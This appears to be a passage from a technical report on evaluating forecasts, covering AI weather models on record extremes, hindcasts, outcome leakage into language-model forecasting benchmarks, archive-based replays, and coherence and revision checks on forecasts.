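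*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that this pattern doesn't show an inability to extrapolate. The three AI models each give a single value, and training on squared error pushes that value towards the average of the possible outcomes. The simulation above shows that even a perfect forecast of the average falls further short of the selected outcomes as they become more extreme.

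*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of score matters. It compares HRES with three AI models on record-breaking weather in 2022, using the same cases and observations for all four. The table gives results for record heat, pooled over forecasts one to ten days ahead. The threat scores can be calculated from the other columns.

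| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that didn't happen | Forecast records per observed record | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.16 |

HRES predicts records too often and the AI models predict them too rarely. When the researchers graded only the cases where a record was broken, as Zhang's team had done, HRES generally came first, but under a threshold-weighted squared error it came last at longer lead times. That score avoids the forecaster's dilemma, but it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so someone who cares mostly about misses could reasonably prefer HRES.

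Most of the differences came from calibration, and the four models' forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), recalibrated each model's forecasts before scoring them. GraphCast then beat HRES on every kind of monthly record at every lead time tested. But the paper fitted the recalibration to the same outcomes it used for scoring, so the result shows the forecasts' potential rather than the performance a user would have got.

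#### Ensembles and record heat

Comparing ensembles is fairer, because both kinds of system then forecast a range of outcomes. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI ensembles clearly beat the European Centre's ensemble at forecasting record heat. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill score of 24% relative to the Centre's ensemble, and WeatherGen had 21%. The statistically corrected version of the Centre's ensemble scored 14%.

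Depending on the delay, 39–45% of records were hotter than every run in the Centre's raw ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. The corrected ensemble did just as well as WeatherNext 2 on this measure, at 9–16%, but worse on the proper scores. It predicted too many records, which this measure doesn't penalise because it includes only records that occurred.

The results also depend on which data count as the truth. Over land in 2022, ERA5 contained about 623,000 record cases and the Centre's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. The AI ensembles had a clear lead when verified against the operational analysis, which their developers had used in training. Against ERA5 that lead largely disappeared, and for some forecasts the physics-based ensemble did better. Against data from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles led again, by 7 to 19%. Observation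 errors are clearly too large to ignore when verifying forecasts of records, even if they may be negligible for ordinary temperatures.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found that four AI ensembles beat the Centre's at forecasting heat two days ahead. The AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better when the threshold was the old record, and 55–62% better when the threshold was higher by two standard deviations of the local yearly maximum for that month.

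This is weaker evidence that AI models can forecast unprecedented heat than it seems, because only 28 cases passed the higher threshold, and some may have come from the same heatwave. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. WeatherNext 2 scored better overall because the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it happened. That excess may partly reflect a mismatch between the ensemble and ERA5, which supplied both the thresholds and the outcomes. For wind, the AI models' lead shrank as the threshold rose, and when forecasting ten days ahead, two of the four AI ensembles did about 5% worse than the physics-based one at the highest threshold.

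#### Storms, rain and longer delays

AI models seem better at forecasting where a cyclone will go than how strong it will be. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than the Centre's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the Centre's analysis.

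Good average accuracy on typhoon tracks can also hide failures on unusual ones. For typhoons from 2020 to 2024, Pangu-Weather predicted tracks more accurately than physics-based models overall, but less accurately when the typhoons made rare sudden turns, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

Forecasts of heavy rain are hard to verify because heavy rain is so local. If a model predicts a storm of the right strength slightly too far east, a point-by-point comparison counts both a false alarm and a miss, whereas a model that predicts no storm gets only the miss. Loveday and Hertneky avoided much of this double penalty by treating all the forecasts in an area around each rain gauge as an ensemble. They compared GraphCast with HRRR, an American physics-based model with a three-kilometre grid, over 32 months of six-hour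 rainfall totals.

When forecasts of rain above the local 99th percentile were scored point by point, GraphCast beat HRRR at every lead time. When they were scored over areas of equal size, HRRR did better at short lead times but not at longer ones. For rain above the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better only six hours ahead, and only over the larger areas. GraphCast also predicted heavy rain much less often than the gauges recorded it.

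Decancq and colleagues found that the European Centre's physics-based model correctly predicted more heat extremes 10 to 15 days ahead than any of six AI models, although it predicted 15–20% fewer than happened. The best AI model, AIFS, correctly predicted 18% of them at ten days and 11% at fifteen. Each AI model produced a single forecast rather than an ensemble, so the study doesn't show how well AI ensembles would predict heat extremes this far ahead.

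### Pooling places instead of waiting

Most of these studies used only a year or so of forecasts. In a stable climate, the chance that next July will break a place's 41-year temperature record for the month is 1 in 42, so an evaluator who watched one place would probably wait decades for one case. In the earlier of their two papers, Biegert and colleagues pooled 29,040 points around the world. In less than a year they had 28,490 cases of record monthly heat, spread over about a third of the points.

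Evaluators who pool places should define extremes relative to the local climate, or a model could look skilful just by predicting that deserts will be hot. They should also account for dependence between cases, because one heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring points. If the score differences for any two of the 28,490 cases had a correlation of 0.01, the cases would count as only about 100 independent ones.

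Pooling also assumes that events in one place are informative about events in another. Sun and colleagues found some support for this. When they removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from FourCastNet's training data, the model could still forecast category 5 cyclones there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

Evaluators can pool some political events in a similar way. If each of 200 countries had a 1% chance of a coup each year, an evaluator would have 300 country-years of outcomes after 18 months, enough to have a reasonable chance of showing that a forecaster who always said 0.1% was wrong. But a severe pandemic would hit most countries at once, so counting each country separately would add little evidence.

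For a one-off event, such as the breakup of a particular currency union, the evaluator cannot pool results from other places. The evaluator can still collect hundreds of unrelated events to which the forecaster gave a probability of 0.1%, and check whether far more than one in a thousand happened. This tests how well the forecaster handles small probabilities in general. The forecast for the currency union could still be badly wrong, especially if the forecaster knows less about currency unions than about the other subjects.

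## Testing on past events: hindcasts and backtests

Pooling places gives an evaluator more outcomes but doesn't shorten the wait for them. Seasonal forecasters, who predict average conditions several months ahead, avoid the wait by testing on the past. Winter forecasts produce one outcome a year, and weather services usually replace a seasonal model within a decade, so real-time forecasts would give them about ten outcomes per model at best. They therefore also run today's model from past start dates, using only what was known at each start date, and compare the results with what happened. Such a run is called a hindcast, or a backtest in finance and machine learning.

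### How seasonal forecasters build a record

SEAS5, the seasonal forecasting system that the European Centre introduced in 2017, has hindcasts from the start of every month from 1981 to 2016, with 25 runs for each start date. To make a hindcast starting on, say, 1 November 1990, forecasters take the state of the atmosphere and ocean on that date from a reanalysis and run the model forward for several months.

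Forecasters then correct the model's bias. A physics-based model drifts from the real climate towards its own, so its January forecasts might be 1.2 degrees too warm on average when it starts in November, but 0.8 degrees too warm when it starts in December. The forecasters calculate the average error for each combination of start month and forecast month, subtract it from the hindcasts, and score the corrected hindcasts. They apply the same correction to this year's forecast.

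The World Meteorological Organization's Standardized Verification System for Long-Range Forecasts recommends hindcasts over as long a period as possible, made in the same way as the real-time forecasts. Seasonal forecasts usually give probabilities for three categories (below, near and above normal), each with a base rate of one in three. To score these, the standard uses reliability diagrams and the relative operating characteristic, a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as a user lowers the probability at which she acts. The area under the curve is the chance that a random year with the event had a higher forecast probability than a random year without it. An area of 0.5 means the forecast probabilities don't distinguish years with the event from years without it.

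For forecasts of a single value, the standard uses a skill score based on the mean squared error, with climatology as the reference. Once the bias is gone, this skill score is

2rk − k²,

where r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and k is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes. If r is 0.5 and the forecasts vary as much as the weather does (k = 1), the skill is zero. Halving the forecasts' departures from normal raises it to 0.25.

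### Why hindcasts can mislead

Even 36 years is a short record. If a system's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes of 36 winters, the 95% range for the true correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.7. Using all twelve start months gives 432 hindcasts, but many cover overlapping periods, and one El Niño can affect most of a year. The SEAS5 hindcasts include only three very strong El Niños (1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16). Running the model more times from each start date makes each hindcast less noisy but doesn't lengthen the record.

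Another danger is artificial skill, which appears when forecasters test a system on the same years they used to tune it. Suppose a forecaster tries 20 useless predictors on 30 winters and keeps the best. That predictor's correlation with the outcomes will typically be about 0.39, high enough to pass the usual significance test. Bias correction can cause a milder version of the same problem. If the forecaster estimates the bias from all 30 winters and then scores the corrected forecasts on those winters, the mean squared error will be about 6% lower than on new winters.

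The usual remedy, which the standard also recommends, is cross-validation. The forecaster leaves out one winter, or several in a row, makes every choice using the others, and then tests on the winter she left out. She repeats this for each winter. She has to pick the predictor again each time, because otherwise the winter she left out has already influenced the result. Cross-validation doesn't remove the influence of what developers already know. They have studied the 1997–98 El Niño for decades, and may have favoured model settings that reproduce it well.

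Changes in the observing network can also make hindcasts misleading. Forecasters in the 1980s had few measurements from below the ocean surface, whereas thousands of drifting floats now supply them. Hindcasts that start in 1985 therefore rely on less complete ocean data and may understate how well the system works today. New data can instead make forecasts worse, as the satellite data added in late 1998 probably did to CFSv2's El Niño forecasts. But hindcasts can look too good if the reanalysis includes observations that arrived too late for forecasters at the time to use.

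Machine-learned models add a more direct problem, because training a model on ERA5 exposes it to most of the winters in a typical hindcast. Developers can keep the test years out of the training data, but other clues may remain. In climate emulators, for example, the carbon dioxide level can indicate the year. A language model's training data may include a plain description of the outcome.

### How outcomes leak into tests of language models

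*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main types of leakage. Feature leakage comes through the information a system receives when it makes the forecast, such as search results, while parametric leakage comes through the model's training data. Paleka and colleagues point out that the choice of questions can also reveal answers, even to a model with no information from after the forecast date.

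They illustrate this with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveller couldn't yet know it. Real datasets contain similar questions. Halawi and colleagues collected questions that settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could not have settled as "no" in that period. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had settled early and so needed no forecasting. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew they had settled by August 2024.

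They did not measure how much models exploit this, but the effect could be large. If a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.20 instead got perfect scores on the 10% of questions that reveal their answers, its average would improve to 0.18. That improvement of 0.02 is as large as the difference between the ministry's two systems.

Writing questions from old news articles creates a different bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. Journalists also stop covering companies that close, so a question generator will rarely produce a question about such a company's later revenue,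 even though it would have been a reasonable question in 2024.

Date-limited searches leak outcomes in two ways. First, a page can be updated but keep its original date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo" and limited the dates to January–September 2024, they found a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Second, search rankings can reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

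Training cut-offs are also inexact. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 normally responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When told that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, because press reports in October had discussed a possible visit. A chatbot's hidden instructions can also contain recent facts, such as who is president.

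For each route, Paleka and colleagues suggest remedies:

| Leak | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Keep a question only if every possible answer could be checked by the test date | Fewer questions |
| Misdated pages | Search a frozen archive, or only sources with reliable dates | Less information than a real forecaster would have |
| Search ranking | Use simple keyword search or an older search model | Worse search results |
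| Training cut-off | Use events after the model's release, or leave a gap of a few months after the cut-off | Less time for questions to settle |

Filtering out articles that mention later events is less reliable. The filter misses some of them, and it may also remove an article whose original version pointed to the wrong answer, which makes the forecaster's task easier than it was at the time.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave models a tool that shows a Wikipedia article as it stood on a chosen date. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used monthly snapshots of news and let the model search only for articles published at least a month before each question was settled. They also trained models on questions written from news articles, and found that leaving in hints about the answers made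 the models worse at forecasting, possibly because the models learned to look for the hints.

### Replaying the past with a frozen archive

Two systems from 2026 test models on recent events while limiting what they can read. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each of 216 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a model could read only what users had written before a cutoff date. For most markets, the cutoff was the last day of the archive. For the rest, it was the day before the market closed. The median gap between the cutoff and the market's close was 23 days.

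The researchers tested nine models with freely available weights, all older than the events they forecast. Each model forecast first from memory alone and then with access to the archive. The researchers also recorded the market price on the forecast date as a human forecast for comparison.

| Model | Brier score from memory | Brier score with the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 |
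| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.281 | 0.242 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.297 | 0.262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.375 | 0.292 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 |

The archive helped eight of the nine models, but three still scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. It helped most on sport, awards and trading, where Reddit users discuss concrete facts. It did the most harm on entertainment, where nearly all the questions were about whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and the models usually got this right from memory, but with the archive they treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that a song would reach the top.

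These results probably overstate the value of searching, because Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose the questions. They kept only markets for which another language model judged that Reddit contained strong evidence for the outcome that occurred. A forecaster can't know in advance which questions those are. They also selected nearly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes, though 83% of the settled markets in their pool were "no". Someone who gave every market a 17% chance of "yes" would score 0.14 on the whole pool but 0.35 on the balanced set, so the test penalises forecasts that match the true base rate.

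*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays events day by day instead. The simulation begins on 24 December 2025. Its 330 questions, written from Al Jazeera articles, settle between 1 January and 28 March 2026. A model can search an archive of 7.36 million news articles, but only up to the current simulated day. It can revise its forecasts, and it learns the answers as questions settle. The researchers blocked access to the web and to files from later dates.

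They had first tried an ordinary search service with date limits. When the simulated date was 30 January, it returned a page dated 9 January that named the medallists in the women's Olympic downhill, a race held on 8 February.

The questions have no fixed list of answers. A model can name up to five, with a probability for each, and its score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors. A single answer given a probability of 1 scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Giving no answer scores 0, which serves as the reference. Among the leading models of spring 2026, only GPT-5.5 started above zero. The models with freely available weights finished below zero when run with their recommended software, but above zero with software that the researchers designed for the task.

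GPT-5.5's top answer was right on 25% of questions, and on 18% without the daily news. When asked each question afresh on the day before the question settled, it got 31% right, so it had not made full use of the news as it arrived. It was also overconfident, giving its top answer a probability of at least 50% in 27% of its wrong final forecasts. On some questions that Polymarket also covered, such as the Super Bowl, it moved towards the right answer before the market did, but on others, such as the Grammys, it did much worse than the market.

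To avoid artificial skill, Goel and colleagues developed their software on questions from May to August 2025, before the test period. They also discarded a question about measles that seemed to settle in 2026, because a model with web search flagged its answer as one that could already be inferred in November 2025.

Some information about outcomes may still leak. A model asked in December who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister, with a date in March, can infer that someone probably will be. FutureSim also relies on stated training cut-offs, which can be inexact. The researchers removed questions that models could answer confidently from older news, and questions that models couldn't answer even with full web access after the event, so 25% is not an estimate of accuracy on news questions in general. With only three months of events, a lucky guess about one major story could affect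 many answers, which also makes gambling for rank easier.

### Language models with old training cut-offs

Neither kind of replay can test long-range forecasts. A ten-year question scored in 2026 has to start in 2016 or earlier, and the training data of a model trained in 2025 covers most of the following decade. One solution is to train a model only on text from before the start date.

Developers could test forecasting methods on twelve past decades instead of waiting until 2146 for twelve new ones. Suppose they trained twelve models with cut-offs ten years apart, from 1900 to 2010, and asked each 1,000 questions about the decade after its cut-off. If the score differences between two forecasting methods had a correlation of 0.1 within each decade and none between decades, the 12,000 questions would count as about 119 independent ones. With the earlier standard deviation of 0.15, that would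 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.04 in the Brier score.

Some models of this kind already exist. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They took short *New York Times* descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from before and after that cutoff, and used a version of the logarithmic score to measure how improbable each description was under the model. The descriptions became more improbable for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the increase levelled off.

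For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on text from 1700 to 1913 and tested it on 2,344 events. Its surprise was also higher for events after its cut-off, while that of a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, was about equal for all periods. This is good evidence that the cut-off works, but it reveals little about forecasting ability. Surprise may be high for a description of a 1960s event because it contains unfamiliar words such as "astronaut", and low surprise doesn't show that the model would have given the event a high probability. Levine and colleagues say they still plan to measure how forecasting performance declines at longer delays.

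Old text can also leak later information. Libraries add stamps and catalogue notes, and publishers add introductions to later editions. Levine and colleagues' model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although they call models trained only on old text "contamination-free by construction". They found that modern tools for transcribing scanned pages can insert modern facts. They also used current Claude models to train theirs to hold a conversation, which they acknowledge influenced its behaviour. To limit this kind of influence, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made of words from the historical source text, plus a short list of common function words.

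Models with more recent cut-offs have produced actual forecasts, mostly in finance. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve small models with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024 and had them rate 61,290 company headlines as good or bad news for the share price. When each model rated only headlines from the year after its cut-off, a rise of one standard deviation in the rating went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330, about a sixth higher. The researchers attribute the difference to the 2024 model's training on text about what happened next. They argue that better training data is unlikely to explain it, partly because in another series of models, those with cut-offs after 2014 all forecast about equally well.

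A developer who can't retrain a model can still test it for memorized outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) does this by giving a model only a company's name and a date, with no news to reason from, and prompting it to recall what happened. If its answers tend to match how the share price moved, its forecasts for that date are suspect.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) offers a longer test period, with a model whose training data ends in 1999. This leaves more than two decades of later events, enough for two non-overlapping ten-year periods. Its developers regard its performance as a conservative lower bound, because limiting the training data makes a model weaker. Models with older cut-offs are weaker for the same reason. Levine and colleagues' model did worse on standard tests than an otherwise identical model trained on web text,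 even after they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. In *Chronologic* (2026), Underwood, Qiu and colleagues tested how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best at assigning high probability to suitable answers, but commercial models were much better at writing their own answers.

Seasonal forecasters use the same model for hindcasts and for next winter's forecast. A model trained only on text from before 1931, however, is a different system from the one a ministry would consult today, even if its developers used the same methods. Good forecasts of the 1930s would be some evidence for those methods, but they wouldn't give the current system a track record.

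### When conditions change

A good hindcast score shows that a system would have done well under past conditions, provided the hindcast has no leaks, uses the current system and covers enough independent outcomes. For next week's weather, that is nearly all a user needs, because the same physical processes will still be at work. It's less reassuring for seasonal forecasts in a warming climate. If "normal" means the average of 1981–2010, a forecaster can now do well by predicting above-normal temperatures almost everywhere. This easy success may exaggerate her ability to predict how one year will differ from the next. Comparing her forecasts with a reference that includes the warming trend would help.

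Words can change meaning too. *NoLBERT* (2025) points out that in the early 1900s "running a program" meant organising an event, while by the end of the century it meant executing computer code. Its developers trained the model only on text from 1976 to 1995, partly to avoid mixing such meanings. A forecaster who learned from a century of text may similarly confuse old political relationships with current ones.

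Evaluators can test for this by using only the earlier years to make every choice, then scoring only the later ones. If skill falls steadily as the gap between the two grows, they should expect lower skill in future forecasts. Ordinary cross-validation can miss this decline because it lets later years help predict earlier ones. Even constant skill from 1930 to 2020 wouldn't guarantee good forecasts of the 2030s, particularly if AI changes the economy in ways without precedent in the record. Poor results are easier to interpret, because a system that had the information it needed and still couldn't beat the base rate in any past decade has given no reason to trust its forecasts for the next one.

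Replays also can't test most advice, because an archive records only the outcome of the option the client chose. Goel and colleagues note that FutureSim works only when the model's actions don't significantly change events.

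## Checks that need no outcome: logical consistency and forecast revisions

Ten-year hindcasts can only test an older system than the one a ministry would consult today. But evaluators can partly check the current system's forecasts for 2040 without waiting until then. They can check whether its probabilities are logically consistent on the day it issues them and, as it updates them, whether the revisions follow the pattern that rational revisions should.

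### How inconsistent forecasts lose money

Some sets of probabilities can't all be right, whatever happens. The chances of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. An event can't be less likely by a later deadline than by an earlier one. The chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first.

A forecaster who breaks one of these rules is certain to lose money if she accepts bets at her own probabilities. Suppose she gives people a 10% chance of landing on Mars by 2035 but, when asked separately, only 7% by 2040. A bettor pays her 7 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if people land by 2040, and she pays him 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if they land by 2035. If people land by 2035, the two payouts cancel, and if nobody lands by 2040, neither ticket pays. Either way he keeps 3 cents, and if people land between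 the two dates, he gets a dollar as well.

Exploiting a conditional probability takes three bets. Suppose the forecaster gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, a 60% chance of raising taxes if it wins, and a 20% chance of both. The last figure should be 30%. The bettor makes these trades:

- He buys a ticket on "wins and raises taxes" for 20 cents.
- He sells a ticket on "raises taxes if it wins" for 60 cents, which he refunds if the party loses.
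- He sells six-tenths of a ticket on "wins" for 30 cents.

He now holds 70 cents. If the party loses, he refunds 60 cents. If it wins and leaves taxes alone, he pays 60 cents on the last ticket. If it wins and raises taxes, he pays out $1.60 and collects $1. He keeps 10 cents in every case.

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all of the forecasts. Forecasts are called coherent when such a distribution exists.

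Incoherent forecasts also always get a worse Brier score than some coherent alternative. If a forecaster gives an event 60% and its negation 50%, changing these to 55% and 45% improves her average score by 0.0025 whether or not the event happens. An evaluator can therefore prove, years before the outcome, that better forecasts were available. The guaranteed improvement is small, though, at an eighth of the 0.02 difference between the ministry's two systems.

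### Do consistent language models forecast better?

Consistency would be more useful to evaluators if it also indicated accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten checks. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all of which settled between May and August 2024. A language model turned these into sets of logically related questions. They then put each question separately to forecasters based on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

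They measured violations in two ways. The arbitrage measure is the largest total improvement in the logarithmic score that corrected probabilities would guarantee. For an event given p and its negation given q, it is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This gives 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and the researchers used that value as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also 10 points from 100%, but they score 0.057 because the logarithmic score gives more weight to errors near 0 or 1. The frequentist measure is based on a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world many times and counts how often each event happens. It expresses a violation in standard deviations of that forecaster's sampling noise.

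The table shows six of the checks. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations, by the arbitrage measure, had worse Brier scores. The failure rates are for OpenAI's o1-mini on the questions from forecasting sites.

| Check | o1-mini's failures | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
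| Rewording A doesn't change its probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| "A and B" equals A times "B given A" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks combined | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the frequentist measure, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. But the forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Part of the relationship probably exists because better models do better at most things. The arbitrage measure added only a little information beyond the exam scores.

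Checks on conditional probabilities seem to be the most informative. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass all ten checks except the last three individual checks in the table. Those three also had the highest correlations on the news questions, perhaps because hedging towards 50% doesn't help a model pass them.

A newer study, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), found a stronger relationship. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning the next day's return. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. One model gave a small fall a probability of 40.00%, a small rise 38.33%, and "one or the other" 81.67%. The first two add up to 78.33%, so a bettor who split a dollar of stakes equally, betting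 on each of the first two events and against the third, could guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents.

Average guaranteed profits ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models ranked in nearly the same order on this measure as on Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. On the same 100 combinations of stock and date, 101 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in guaranteed profit, but only 32 did in Brier score. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could distort their Brier scores.

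A model's incoherence depends heavily on how the questions are asked. When Andrews and Sarkar added an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence usually increased. It almost disappeared when they asked all 14 questions at once. An evaluator should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, as different users would.

Both studies also applied their checks to distant dates. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of questions that settle by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents, over three times the profit for the next day. The checks therefore work at any delay, but these studies don't show that coherent models are more accurate at long delays, because the questions used to compare coherence with accuracy settled within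 days or months.

### How much a forecast should move

A forecaster who gives an event 60% today, but expects to give it 70% next week, should say 70% now. Her expected future probability should equal her current one. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale. She will still revise her forecasts, but nobody should be able to use what she already knows to predict whether the revisions will be up or down on average.

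This also limits how much her probabilities should move. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). If a forecast changes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The expected value of p′ is p, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, regardless of what news arrives or how often the forecaster updates.

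Uncertainty is zero once a question settles, so a forecast that starts at p should have total movement of p(1 − p) on average, including the final step to 0 or 1. That is 0.25 for a forecast starting at 50% and 0.1875 for one starting at 25%. For example, the chance of two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%. Half the time the first toss is tails, and the forecast drops to 0, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The average of the two is 0.1875.

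Evaluators can compare a forecast's movement so far with the fall in its uncertainty before the question is resolved. But a single question provides little evidence. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for a rational forecaster who starts at 50%, total movement exceeds about 2.07 at most 5% of the time. A forecaster who swung between 40% and 60% every month would take more than four years to reach that limit.

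Pooling many questions makes the test stronger, though linked questions add less evidence than independent ones. In one simulation where forecasters overreacted moderately to each piece of news, the test detected the overreaction 10% of the time with ten questions and 62% of the time with a hundred.

### Revisions by people and language models

Too much movement in a person's forecasts suggests that she overreacts to news or forgets earlier evidence, while too little suggests that she underreacts or clings to her first view. Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in one half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the other half. Forecasts from a baseball website's algorithm moved 7% too little.

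Overreaction and underreaction can cancel out in this test. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most daily news is weak evidence about 2040, so overreaction may be the more common error in long-range forecasts.

Random variation in answers also adds movement. If a language model's answers each contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, each revision adds 0.005 on average. Weekly forecasts of the same question would add about 0.26 in a year, which is more than the total movement expected for a question that starts at 50%. Evaluators can reduce the noise by averaging several answers each time.

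*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models revise their probabilities while reasoning. GPT-4o estimated the probability expressed at each step of a model's reasoning. The score measures how strongly the starting probability predicts the change that follows. A rational reasoner would score zero. A score of 0.04 means that a starting probability 10 percentage points higher goes with an extra upward change of 0.4 points per step.

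When models reasoned step by step, scores were positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, so the models tended to become more committed to their first view. The average score on forecasting questions was 0.037, and set-ups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. Noise in GPT-4o's estimates probably doesn't explain the positive scores, because independent noise in the starting estimate lowers the score. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) includes a correction for that bias.

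Models can also overreact. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found that when Qwen3-32B revised its forecasts of artificial data series upward, the outcomes tended to fall below the forecast. This test needs outcomes, unlike the other two.

### Run-to-run jumpiness in weather forecasts

Weather services run their models several times a day, so Saturday's forecast may change many times before Saturday. Forecasters call large or frequent reversals jumpiness. In *Forecast Jumpiness*, from a training course at the European Centre, Hewson (2017) pointed out that among three successive forecasts, the second change reverses the first about half the time, as one would expect if each revision is equally likely to go up or down. If the forecasts were independent noise around a fixed value, reversals would happen two-thirds of the time. Forecasters can set a minimum size to avoid counting trivial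 reversals.

The flip-flop index measures the size of the reversals. *AICON* (2026) describes it as the sum of the differences between consecutive forecasts, counting only those where the new forecast is further from the final value than the previous one. If Saturday's temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, forecasts of 16, 18, 17 and 20 have an index of 1, while 16, 17, 18 and 20 have an index of 0. This version needs the final value, which weather forecasters get within days.

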